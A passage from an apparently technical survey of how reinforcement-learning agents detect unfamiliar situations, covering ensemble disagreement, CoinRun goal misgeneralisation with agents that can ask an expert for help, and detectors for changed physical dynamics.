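Designers could choose the settings better by deliberately leaving part of the known range out of training. For example, they could train an ensemble on cars moving at up to 13 m/s and check whether its alarm responds to cars moving at between 13 and 15 m/s. This would expose a prior that is too weak for that change, but the cancellation might still carry over to other kinds of change.

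### Networks that share their targets

Networks in an ensemble can also agree because they train on the same targets. In Q-learning, the target for an action includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Each network can compute its own target, or all of them can share one.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that sharing a target among ensemble members was the most common choice in offline reinforcement learning. In this setting, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and needs to be pessimistic about actions the data don't cover. Designers typically make the shared target pessimistic, for instance by using the lowest of the members' predictions or the mean minus the standard deviation.

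They analysed both choices mathematically for very wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Let $d_k$ be what remains of network $k$'s starting values after training, as in the bracket of the earlier example. When each network uses its own targets, its deviation at one state also enters the target for the state before it, so deviations build up along the route. In a simplified case with a single number $c$ for how strongly a prediction at one state depends on the targets at another, the deviations add up to

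$$d_k\,(1 + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c^2 + \dots) = \frac{d_k}{1 - \gamma c}$$

If $\gamma c = 0.8$, the total is $5d_k$. With shared targets, every network receives the same number for the next state, and only the last deviation, $d_k$, remains. The standard deviation is then five times smaller and the variance 25 times smaller, however uncertain the rest of the route is.

A pessimistic shared target keeps some of this uncertainty by lowering the values, but a monitor that measures only the disagreement between networks misses that part. The ensembles at the intersection don't have this problem, since each network trains on its own target. It is more likely to arise when someone adds an alarm to an existing algorithm with shared targets.

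Ghasemipour and colleagues also illustrated how the estimate should behave. Their agent always moves right along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right end. They removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33. States to the left of this gap are familiar, but their value is uncertain because the agent must cross the gap to reach the reward. An ensemble with separate targets correctly gave these states wide uncertainty. Such an estimate could provide a warning before a vehicle enters unfamiliar territory.

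Shared targets can even turn pessimism into optimism, because it is mathematically possible for the penalty for uncertainty to change sign. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulations of a simple artificial task. The lower bounds looked reasonable in the world with the gap, but agents with shared pessimistic targets failed completely on harder tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. Ensembles with separate targets did well on the same mazes, even though the two programs differed by only two lines of code.

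### Disagreement in large networks

An ensemble's predictions may also differ less when its networks are larger. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* reported this for image classifiers without explaining it. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network behaves somewhat like an ensemble because its layers average over many units.

Averaging reduces disagreement. If the outputs of individual networks have a variance of 4.67, the averages of independent groups of four have a variance of 1.17. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value, even when the networks within each group still disagree strongly.

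Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, the disagreement between groups of networks collapsed as the groups got larger, and detection of these pictures slowly got worse. These groups were actual ensembles. Kirsch hypothesizes that single large networks average internally in the same way, but acknowledges that other explanations could account for the results.

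In a second experiment, Kirsch widened simple networks for handwritten digits. Their accuracy stayed about the same, and their disagreement fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Disagreement was still higher on clothing than on digits, and it separated the two slightly better than before. An uncertainty threshold chosen for a smaller model could therefore miss nearly all unfamiliar images when used with a larger one, but might work well if reset.

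Network size may not be the only cause. Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks for their world with the gap from 32 to 32,768 units. The variance almost disappeared when they scaled the weights by a method common in theoretical work. But even the widest networks showed the expected uncertainty under another method, which lets very wide networks keep learning features from the data. They suspect that feature learning makes the difference but have no rigorous explanation. Kirsch instead suggests breaking a large network into varied smaller ones and measuring how much they disagree. In experiments with simple networks and modern vision models, this recovered some of the lost uncertainty.

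### Why ensembles remain the baseline

Despite these weaknesses, ensembles are the strongest practical starting point. Ghasemipour and colleagues, and Kirsch, cite earlier comparisons in which ensembles of separately trained networks matched or beat more elaborate methods on ordinary prediction tasks. At the intersection, an alarm based on an ensemble prevented collisions in traffic the agent had not trained for. The alarm also worked when each ensemble member learned a whole distribution of returns. Ensembles did poorly in the PPO comparison, but the agents there had barely learned their tasks.

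The maze experiments provide the clearest evidence from reinforcement learning. On the two versions of the largest maze, agents scored 73 and 71 with 64 separate networks, and 47 and 58 with four. The best earlier methods in the comparison scored 40 and 48. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried designs that need less computation because the members share most of their weights. These performed comparably on simpler tasks but were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings. The bootstrap networks on Sedlmeier's grid also shared their hidden layers, so their good results may not carry over to harder problems.

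Separate networks require a lot of computation. Training with 64 of them ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. For the intersection, training ten networks with priors took 72 hours on a desktop computer, while training a single network took 12 hours. Much of this work can run in parallel, but a vehicle also has to evaluate every network each time it makes a decision.

More networks can't replace missing kinds of experience, however. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that their ensembles sometimes needed an extra penalty on actions outside the data, particularly when all the recordings came from experts. Such recordings contain few bad actions, so the networks have little basis for predicting their results. An ensemble trained only on careful drivers' journeys might have the same difficulty predicting what happens when a truck pulls out too late.

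## The CoinRun agent that did not represent the coin

More experience doesn't help an ensemble if its networks discard the detail that later changes. One example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a coin lies at the right-hand end of every training level. When researchers moved the coin, a trained agent usually still ran to the end of the level. An agent that could ask for help mostly did so only after reaching the end.

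### A coin that was always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts on the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach the coin. The level ends when the agent hits an obstacle, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps, and only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so training can include any number of them, but in every level an agent that keeps running to the right past the obstacles also gets the coin.

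In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the coin from the end of the level by placing it at random in the test levels. Their agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal. They found the same in mazes. An agent trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, usually went to a yellow gem rather than a red line.

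An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. According to *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that switched at random between running right and jumping right. The small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### An agent that could ask for help

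*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would ask for help when it met a moved coin. The researchers trained a "weak" agent with PPO on ordinary levels and an "expert" on levels with moved coins. The expert stood in for a human supervisor. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one time step. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

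The weak agent's network gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tried five signals of uncertainty:

- a low probability for the most likely action
- a low value for the highest logit
- a low probability for the action the agent picked
- a low logit for that action
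- a high entropy (widely spread probabilities)

They set the thresholds by running the weak agent on ordinary levels and recording each signal at every step. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks for help when its highest probability is lower than in 80 per cent of those steps.

All five signals improved the agent's results on the test levels, even when it very rarely asked the expert for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But a threshold at a given percentile led to requests in almost exactly that percentage of test steps, which is also how often the agent would have asked on ordinary levels. Moving the coin therefore hardly changed how often the signals indicated uncertainty. These are overall rates, so a rise in one part of the level could have offset a fall in another. The expert's actions also affected which situations the agent met.

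The agent also timed its requests poorly, asking most often at the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have detected that there was no coin at the wall and that the level was not ending as usual. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent had little or no experience of standing against the wall, because in training it touched the coin beside the wall first, which ended the level. That position would be unfamiliar even to a network that did not represent coins.

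An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than one that used any of the five signals to decide when to ask. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work well because they bring in the expert earlier. For instance, an agent that spends ten steps near the coin and asks with a probability of 20 per cent at each step has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one expert action there. Help from a good expert raises the score even if the requests are unrelated to novelty.

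### Evidence on whether the network encoded the coin

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, which trains a separate network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. One version took the raw image as input, and the other took the weak agent's features, the numbers in the last layer before its output. The feature version clearly beat the five signals, while the image version barely did. Neither did better than random requests, and they found no link between the coin's appearance and the feature version's requests.

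To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two more policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies decided whether the weak agent or the expert should act. Such training would be unrealistic in practice, but it shows how well a policy can do with each type of input.

| Input to the policy | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
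| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies far outperformed every other method, but only the one given the raw image used the coin to decide when to ask the expert for help. The one given the weak agent's features tended to ask near ledges. The coin lay on a ledge in much of its training, so an expert who took over there often led the agent to the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not capture the coin's existence.

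The evidence for this is good but indirect, because a policy trained for reward might ignore a coin that its input encodes if ledges are a good enough guide. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with image classifiers. It trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images and treated the remaining errors as a limit that no detector based on those features could beat.

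Results from other CoinRun agents are mixed. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, which predicts future reward, on 950 images. Its average prediction was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. However, when they mapped which pixels most affected the prediction, both the coin and the end wall stood out. Their agents also missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes features in a CoinRun network that detect various objects in the game. Perhaps the early layers of such networks detect the coin, but the later layers, which determine the action, contain little or no information about it.

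### Why more output heads would not help

If the features really omit the coin, no uncertainty estimate that uses only those features can respond to it. Let $x$ be a scene with a coin in the middle of the level, and $x'$ the same scene without the coin, which is familiar from training. Let $\phi$ be the part of the network that computes the features, and let $h_1, \dots, h_K$ be any number of output heads that receive only these features. If $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$, then for every head

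$$h_k(\phi(x)) = h_k(\phi(x'))$$

Each head gives the same output for both scenes, so the mean, variance and entropy of these outputs are also the same. The uncertainty estimate for the scene with the moved coin therefore equals the estimate for a familiar scene, which training usually makes low.

The proof holds for any number of heads, however they were trained. It applies to the five signals and to Deep SVDD on the weak agent's features. It also applies to random priors that take the features as their input, and to dropout in later layers, which gives the same spread of outputs for both scenes. Li and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, whose logits also depend only on the features.

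Two images seldom have exactly the same features, but similar features are enough to limit how much the uncertainty estimate can rise. Suppose the features differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and a change of one unit in the features changes any head's output by at most $L$. Each output then changes by at most $L\varepsilon$, and so does the standard deviation across the heads. With $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a standard deviation of 0.3 on a familiar scene can rise to at most 0.4 when the coin appears. For example, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its features to detect dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped so much that the detector scored 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

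The bootstrap agents on Sedlmeier's grid also had heads on shared layers, and they detected the swapped start and goal well. This is consistent with the proof because the goal's position varied during training and affected the value of every move, so the shared layers had to encode it. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the wall indicates the coin's position, so a network can ignore the coin without losing any reward.

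### Ensembles that predicted falls into lava

The proof does not apply to separately trained networks, because each computes its own features. If some of them still respond to the coin, the networks' predictions can differ when it appears. But Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from several random starting points, so separate networks may well all learn to ignore the coin.

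An ensemble did provide useful warnings in an earlier CoinRun experiment, where the danger was lava. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, removed all the other obstacles and trained five PPO agents separately on the same small set of levels. They then tested the agents on 1,000 new ones. Combining the agents' choices of action did not significantly reduce falls into lava, but their critics' predictions helped to forecast the falls. The researchers combined the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five predictions into a single number,

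$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

and adjusted the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The agent would call for help when $U$ crossed a threshold. With 10 training levels, including $\sigma$ gave better forecasts of a fall in the next step than using the mean alone. It helped less when the forecast covered the next ten steps or when the agents had trained on more levels.

The new levels in these tests came from the same distribution as the training levels, with the coin still on the right and only the arrangement of ground and lava changed. Agents lost 5 points for falling into lava, so training favored encoding lava in their networks, and with only ten training levels, the critics' estimates could easily differ on new arrangements. Neither condition applies to a moved coin. If all five critics ignored the coin, as the critic that Langosco and colleagues examined seemed to, $\sigma$ would be the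 same with and without it.

Even for lava, the warning would often come too late. An agent falls into lava a few steps after a bad jump and can't change course in mid-air, so help one step before the fall can't save it. Kenton and colleagues had more success in a small grid world, where the agent touches the lava immediately after choosing the wrong move. There, averaging nine networks reduced the number of catastrophes, as did a separate classifier that blocked moves it predicted would be catastrophic.

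### Reading the raw image

The proof also doesn't apply to a detector that reads the raw image, but such a detector has to detect the coin among everything else that varies. Trinh and colleagues think their raw-image version did poorly because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Deep SVDD also computes its own features, and it was trained only on images from levels with the coin on the right, so it had no examples showing that a coin elsewhere mattered.

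A detector that is only slightly sensitive to the coin produces many false alarms. Suppose its threshold flags 10 per cent of familiar images, and a misplaced coin is visible in 100 of 1,000 steps. If the detector flags 15 of those 100 steps and 90 of the other 900, six out of seven requests for help occur when no misplaced coin is visible.

Li and colleagues show why it is hard to make such a detector more selective. They measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training images, and detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the most useful directions in the features. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse for others. A designer who knew that the coin might move could build a detector for misplaced coins,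 but could also move the coin in some of the training levels.

Varying the coin's position during training works well. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of training levels, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. In both cases, an agent that ignores the coin loses reward, so training favours networks that encode it.

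People can also provide that reason through labels. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained a classifier to recognise states from which a robot can't recover, such as after it has pushed an object off a table. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first by binary search instead of labelling every step. On object manipulation tasks, the robot asked for help only about 100 times in 3 million training steps. Its requests depend on a consequence that people have labelled, so they don't require its uncertainty to rise. But it asks only once it is stuck, and someone has to be there to rescue it.

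### Confidence in an answer and familiarity with the input

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong measure for detecting unfamiliar images. A classifier trained on cats and dogs estimates which of the two an image is more likely to show, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images. A familiar image can also cause uncertainty if it contains several kinds of object, because more than one label is then correct.

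The weak CoinRun agent was usually confident enough to run past a misplaced coin without asking for help, even though the coin's position was unfamiliar. It may also have low confidence in a familiar level. If two jumps seem equally good, it may give each a probability of 50 per cent, which makes its highest action probability low.

Li and colleagues extend their criticism to epistemic uncertainty. They argue that unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about a model's parameters, and with it the model's epistemic uncertainty, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a single Bayesian layer, on top of fixed features, to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data increased, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

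CoinRun is a counterexample to the general argument. Running right and fetching the coin both earn the full reward in every ordinary level, so no amount of training on those levels can distinguish the two rules. A learner that treated both as possible would remain uncertain about what to do when the coin was in the middle of the level. The agent should therefore have had high epistemic uncertainty there, but its signals missed this because they came from a single network that had learned to run right. Li and colleagues are right that confidence is a poor measure of familiarity, but their argument doesn't show that ideal epistemic uncertainty would fail in the same way.

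A poor measure of familiarity can still indicate reasonably well when an agent needs help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments that included grid worlds, video games and a simulated robot arm. Each step of expert control lowered the score. Methods based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, and in a few they came close to the best achievable result. In one game, they distinguished difficult but familiar obstacles from new kinds of gap.

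The comparison with Deep SVDD may be unfair. In the main text, the agent hands over control when an observation is far from the familiar ones, but in the appendix it does the opposite, handing over when the anomaly score is low. If the experiments followed the appendix, that could explain some of Deep SVDD's poor results.

No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Danesh and colleagues also trained policies directly on the test environments, as in the earlier CoinRun study. In 15 of the 19, these policies did better with the raw observation than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. The difference was smaller in the grid worlds, where the observations are simple and the agent's features contain most of the relevant information. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to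 act alone doesn't acquire useful uncertainty information that other programs can easily extract.

These experiments include CoinRun, but the test levels are harder versions of the training levels, and the researchers did not move the coin. Their method for choosing a threshold would not expose that problem either. No expert is available during training, so they use the trained agent as the expert and a less-trained copy as the agent that needs help, both on training levels. In CoinRun, those levels would have the coin on the right. Even if someone moved the coin, the stand-in expert would probably run past it too.

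## When the world moves differently but looks the same

A detector that reads the raw image could in principle find a misplaced coin, but other changes don't show in any single image or sensor reading. A robot may carry a heavier load, a road may become slippery, or other road users may react in a new way, while each observation still resembles those from training. These changes alter the transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

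*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) lists mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of others as reasons this function may change after deployment. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such changes from sensory anomalies, which alter the agent's observations but not the environment.

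### A cart with oiled bearings

Once training ends, an ensemble's disagreement about an action is a fixed function $u(s,a)$. It doesn't depend on the next state, so it can't distinguish black ice from dry asphalt. Better features might help in CoinRun, but neither they nor more networks would help here, because the inputs on ice and asphalt are identical.

Suppose a cart's motor can speed it up or slow it down by 3 m/s², while friction in the bearings always slows it by 2 m/s². The policy picks an action every 0.1 seconds, so the cart gains 0.1 m/s per step when it accelerates. In training, the cart drove at all speeds from 0 to 3 m/s, and the variance of the value ensemble was 0.02 throughout. Oiling the bearings then halves the friction to 1 m/s², so the cart now gains 0.2 m/s per step when it accelerates.

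| Step | Speed | Predicted next speed | Actual next speed | Prediction error | Value variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.2 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.4 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.02 |

Every speed in the table is familiar, so the value variance stays at 0.02. The predictions come from a separate model $f$, which learned during training how the cart moves. Its error, or residual, is

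$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t) \rVert$$

If bumps and sensor noise gave this model errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s in training, a designer might set the threshold at three standard deviations, or 0.06 m/s. The error on the first step after the change exceeds that threshold.

The early warning matters when the cart has to stop. Suppose the policy starts braking one metre before a wall, at 3 m/s. The motor and the old friction together stopped the cart in 0.9 metres. With half the friction it needs 1.125 metres, so it hits the wall at 1 m/s. Halfway to the wall it is moving at 2.24 m/s instead of 2 m/s. If training never included that speed so close to the wall, the value variance may finally rise, but the motor is already braking as hard as it can.

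Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) say in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that uncertainty estimation cannot detect a shift in transition dynamics. This is true for a single state and action, but not always for a whole episode, because changed dynamics can lead an agent into unfamiliar states.

A threshold on single errors has weaknesses too. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one familiar step in 370 exceeds three standard deviations, which gives this cart a false alarm every 37 seconds on average. Small changes also take a long time to detect. If friction fell by only a tenth, the cart would gain an extra 0.02 m/s per step, and the error would exceed the threshold only about once in 44 steps. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) adds up the errors instead:

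$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the actual speed minus the predicted speed, and $k$ is a small allowance that keeps the total near zero in familiar driving. With $k = 0.01$ and an alarm threshold of 0.1, the total grows by an average of 0.01 per step after the small change and triggers the alarm after about ten steps.

The argument about identical inputs applies only partly to the pedestrians who did not step aside. The MIT robot's networks received a history of observations and actions, so once a pedestrian had failed to turn, the input contained evidence of it. The variance still did not have to rise, because the networks had learned to predict collisions, not the pedestrian's next step. A separate model of that step could have shown an error as soon as the pedestrian failed to turn.

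### Perturbed states, actions and transitions

Charpentier and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates under different kinds of change. Their agents learned to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), swing up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and land a spacecraft (LunarLander). The four estimators were dropout with 80 passes, an ensemble of 80 networks, deep kernel learning and posterior networks. The last two estimate uncertainty from how close a state's features are to those of the training data.

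The researchers perturbed one part of the task at a time, with increasing strength. For states, they multiplied the observations by a random factor. For actions, they varied the force on the cart in one task and replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones in the other two. For transitions, they changed physical parameters such as gravity and the length of the pole.

Deep kernel learning and posterior networks consistently gave higher uncertainty when the states were perturbed. Charpentier and colleagues had proved, under certain assumptions, that both methods become highly uncertain as a state's values grow without limit. That proof doesn't help with oiled bearings, since a cart moving at 1.4 m/s is not an extreme state. Perturbed actions were the hardest to detect, and none of the four methods offers a guarantee for them. The network receives the action the agent chose, not the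 force that acts on the cart.

A flat uncertainty estimate under perturbed transitions would not necessarily have been a failure, because all four agents still earned high rewards there when they chose actions by sampling from their epistemic uncertainty, for instance by following one random ensemble member. The study calculated detection scores only for a more extreme test, in which random noise replaced every observation, and dropout and the ensemble did poorly even on that test.

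### Predicting what comes next

Danesh and Fern built their detectors around prediction error. They used seven simulated tasks, including LunarLander and several with walking bodies, and recorded 10,000 normal episodes of a trained policy in each. They also made 1,000 episodes for each of eight anomalies. Each anomaly began at a random time and lasted until the episode ended. Four anomalies affected the sensors. The others were wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or engines.

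The experiments excluded changes that made the policy fail almost at once, because a fall is easy to detect. Changes in dynamics still tended to reduce reward more than sensor faults did. In LunarLander, the average reward fell from 213.5 to 185.8 with random sensor noise and to 81.0 with altered engines. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping body, raising gravity by at most about 7 per cent cut the reward by 45 per cent.

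Their main detector was an ensemble of five recurrent networks, which predict future observations from past ones. Each network draws eight possible values $\hat{o}_t^{(i)}$ for the observation at time $t$, and the anomaly score is their average distance from the actual observation $o_t$:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} \lvert o_t - \hat{o}_t^{(i)} \rvert_1$$

CUSUM then turns the scores into an alarm. Danesh and Fern tried predictions 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead. Average detection was similar for all three, but longer predictions helped detect slow sensor drift. They also delay the alarm, because a detector can't check a 20-step prediction until 20 steps have passed. Danesh and Fern describe overall performance as non-trivial and see considerable room for improvement on most anomalies.

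To score a detector, they compared the steps before an anomaly with those after it in the same episode. This could overstate the performance of a detector whose score rises over time anyway, for example as a spacecraft nears the ground. A newer benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), addresses this by comparing anomalous steps with normal ones at matching times. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the benchmark tested eight detectors on nine anomalies in LunarLander.

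In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Nasvytis and colleagues report that PEDM tied with Danesh and Fern's detector on the older benchmarks. Haider and colleagues also created four new benchmarks, with changes such as altered gravity or body parts that moved faster by a constant factor. PEDM beat the other detectors on almost all of these, and Danesh and Fern's detector did significantly worse than on the older ones.

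### Errors that follow one another

A detector that predicts one step ahead can miss a change that connects one error to the next. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a robot's camera, which distorts a whole series of readings in the same way. They simulated such faults with noise that partly repeats its previous value:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Each noise value $Y_t$ is independent of the last when $\phi = 0$, but the noise drifts slowly when $\phi = 0.95$, a value used in the paper's illustrations.

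For example, suppose an object stands still and a one-step detector predicts that each reading of its position will equal the last. If $\varepsilon_t$ has a variance of 1 and $\phi = 0$, the prediction error has a variance of 2, because two independent noise values contribute to it. With $\phi = 0.95$, the variance of the noise rises from 1 to about 10.3, but the variance of the prediction error falls to about 1.03. Judged by the detector's error, conditions appear to have improved, even though the readings are much less accurate.

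Nasvytis and colleagues added correlated noise to the observations in one set of tests and, in another, to the underlying state, which changes the dynamics. They found that state-of-the-art detectors could not identify these anomalies. Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics from a series of observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between values several steps apart. It then scores these statistics with isolation forests, a standard method for finding unusual data points. DEXTER detected the anomalies reliably, and a version with CUSUM needed significantly fewer steps to detect them.

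### Transition estimation and its guarantee

Prashant and colleagues tested several of these detectors alongside a new one of their own, which consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. These networks compress the next state into a few numbers, then reconstruct it from those numbers and the current state. They reconstruct common transitions accurately and rare ones poorly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a residual.

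For each of four tasks, the researchers ran 1,000 unchanged episodes, 500 with randomly perturbed actions and 500 with altered physical parameters. Some alterations were extreme. In CartPole, gravity was 10 in training and ranged from 0.1 to 50 in the tests. The table gives the ROC-AUC for detecting altered parameters, where random guessing scores 0.5. DropConnect is a variant of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of units.

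| Detector | LunarLander | Ant | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, from Sedlmeier and colleagues | 0.583 | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| DropConnect | 0.548 | 0.641 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| PEDM | 0.632 | 0.853 | 0.700 | 0.647 |
| DEXTER | 0.581 | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.633 |
| Transition estimation | 0.714 | 0.860 | 0.696 | 0.737 |

DEXTER performed close to chance on Ant, a four-legged walking body, and dropout performed worse than chance. On LunarLander, DropConnect, dropout and DEXTER were only slightly better than chance. But DropConnect had the best score on CartPole, perhaps because extreme gravity soon puts the pole into unfamiliar positions.

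The ranking also depends on the type of change. With perturbed actions, DEXTER beat PEDM on all four tasks and transition estimation on three, including Ant, where it scored 0.829 against 0.768.

Prashant and colleagues say their detector is guaranteed to catch a chosen share of out-of-distribution transitions. They run the trained policy for $M$ steps in the training environment and sort the errors of all $N$ autoencoders from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position $\delta M N$ in this list, and the detector raises an alarm if all $N$ errors for a new transition reach it. They state a detection rate of $1-\delta$, provided the list is large and represents the errors encountered in training.

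Those conditions concern only errors on familiar transitions. The guarantee also requires errors on changed transitions to be, as a group, at least as large. The drifting noise in the earlier example violates this requirement for a one-step detector because it makes the errors smaller.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee comes with many false alarms. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a single autoencoder, 95 per cent of errors on familiar transitions lie above the threshold. The detector would therefore catch at least 95 per cent of changed transitions, but it would also raise an alarm on about 95 per cent of familiar ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use five autoencoders to reduce false alarms, requiring all five errors to reach the threshold. This requirement also weakens the guarantee. If each autoencoder misses a different 5 per cent of changed transitions,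 the detector catches only 75 per cent.

Conformal prediction, the technique that sets the threshold, is more often used to limit false alarms. A threshold near the top of the range of errors seen in familiar conditions would keep false alarms to about 5 per cent as long as conditions stayed the same, but it would not guarantee any limit on missed detections. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the scores in the table, because ROC-AUC covers all possible thresholds.

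### Critics trained to disagree

Another approach prepares the uncertainty estimate for altered dynamics in advance. Domain randomisation trains a policy in simulations with varied physical parameters, so that it can cope with a real robot whose exact parameters are unknown. It is hard to tell when the variation is sufficient without trying the policy on the robot. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between critics to decide when it is.

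They collect one set of data from the normal simulation and another from a simulation with altered parameters. On normal data, each critic $Q_i$ learns to match its own target $y_i$ as usual. On altered data, an additional term pushes it away from that target:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{(Q_i - y_i)^2}_{\text{normal data}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{e^{-(Q_i - y_i)^2/2w^2}}_{\text{altered data}}$$

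The second term is largest when the critic matches its target. Its width $w$ is 0.01, so the term is practically zero once a critic misses by 0.1. It doesn't require critics to miss in different directions. If two critics both had a target of 5 and both predicted 6, the term would be close to zero even though the critics agreed. The method relies on the critics' different random starting weights to keep their predictions different.

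Before deployment, Danesh and colleagues calculate the critics' variance on recordings from the real environment. If it exceeds a threshold, they widen the range of simulated parameters, train further and check again. In simulated tests with a heavier Ant, this variance consistently separated familiar from unfamiliar masses, which none of the comparison methods did. As the training range widened, the variance on data from the target environment fell and the policy earned more reward there.

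The method was also tested on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. Ten recordings were first made on the real robot while it ran a safe default controller. A policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body failed the variance check. After further training with up to 3 kg, it passed. The robot then walked for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and smooth terrazzo, and carried a 3 kg load, without a failure. These trials support approving the policy after its further training, but they don't show that the earlier version would have failed on the robot.

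These critics still receive only a state and an action. If the normal and altered simulations produced exactly the same states and actions, the first term would train the critics to agree on them while the second pushed the critics away from their targets. After training, the variance would be the same for both simulations. The method can therefore tell the simulations apart only if the altered dynamics also change which states and actions occur, as a much heavier robot body probably does. For the cart with oiled bearings, it could respond only to unusual combinations of speed and position.

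Danesh and colleagues argue that any change in dynamics must alter the true action values and that the critics' variance will reliably detect this, but neither step holds in general. If every action earned the same reward, the values would be the same under any dynamics. And a change in the true values doesn't affect the outputs of critics that have finished training.

### Changes that nobody chose

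Critics trained to disagree about heavier robots may still agree about a worn motor or a loose joint. Danesh and colleagues concede in their theoretical appendix that low variance does not prove an environment is familiar unless training covered the whole range of possible parameters, because critics could agree by coincidence in a region they never trained on. The researchers also choose the parameter ranges by hand and vary only one parameter at a time. They warn that unrepresentative recordings from the real environment could lead to overconfident policies.

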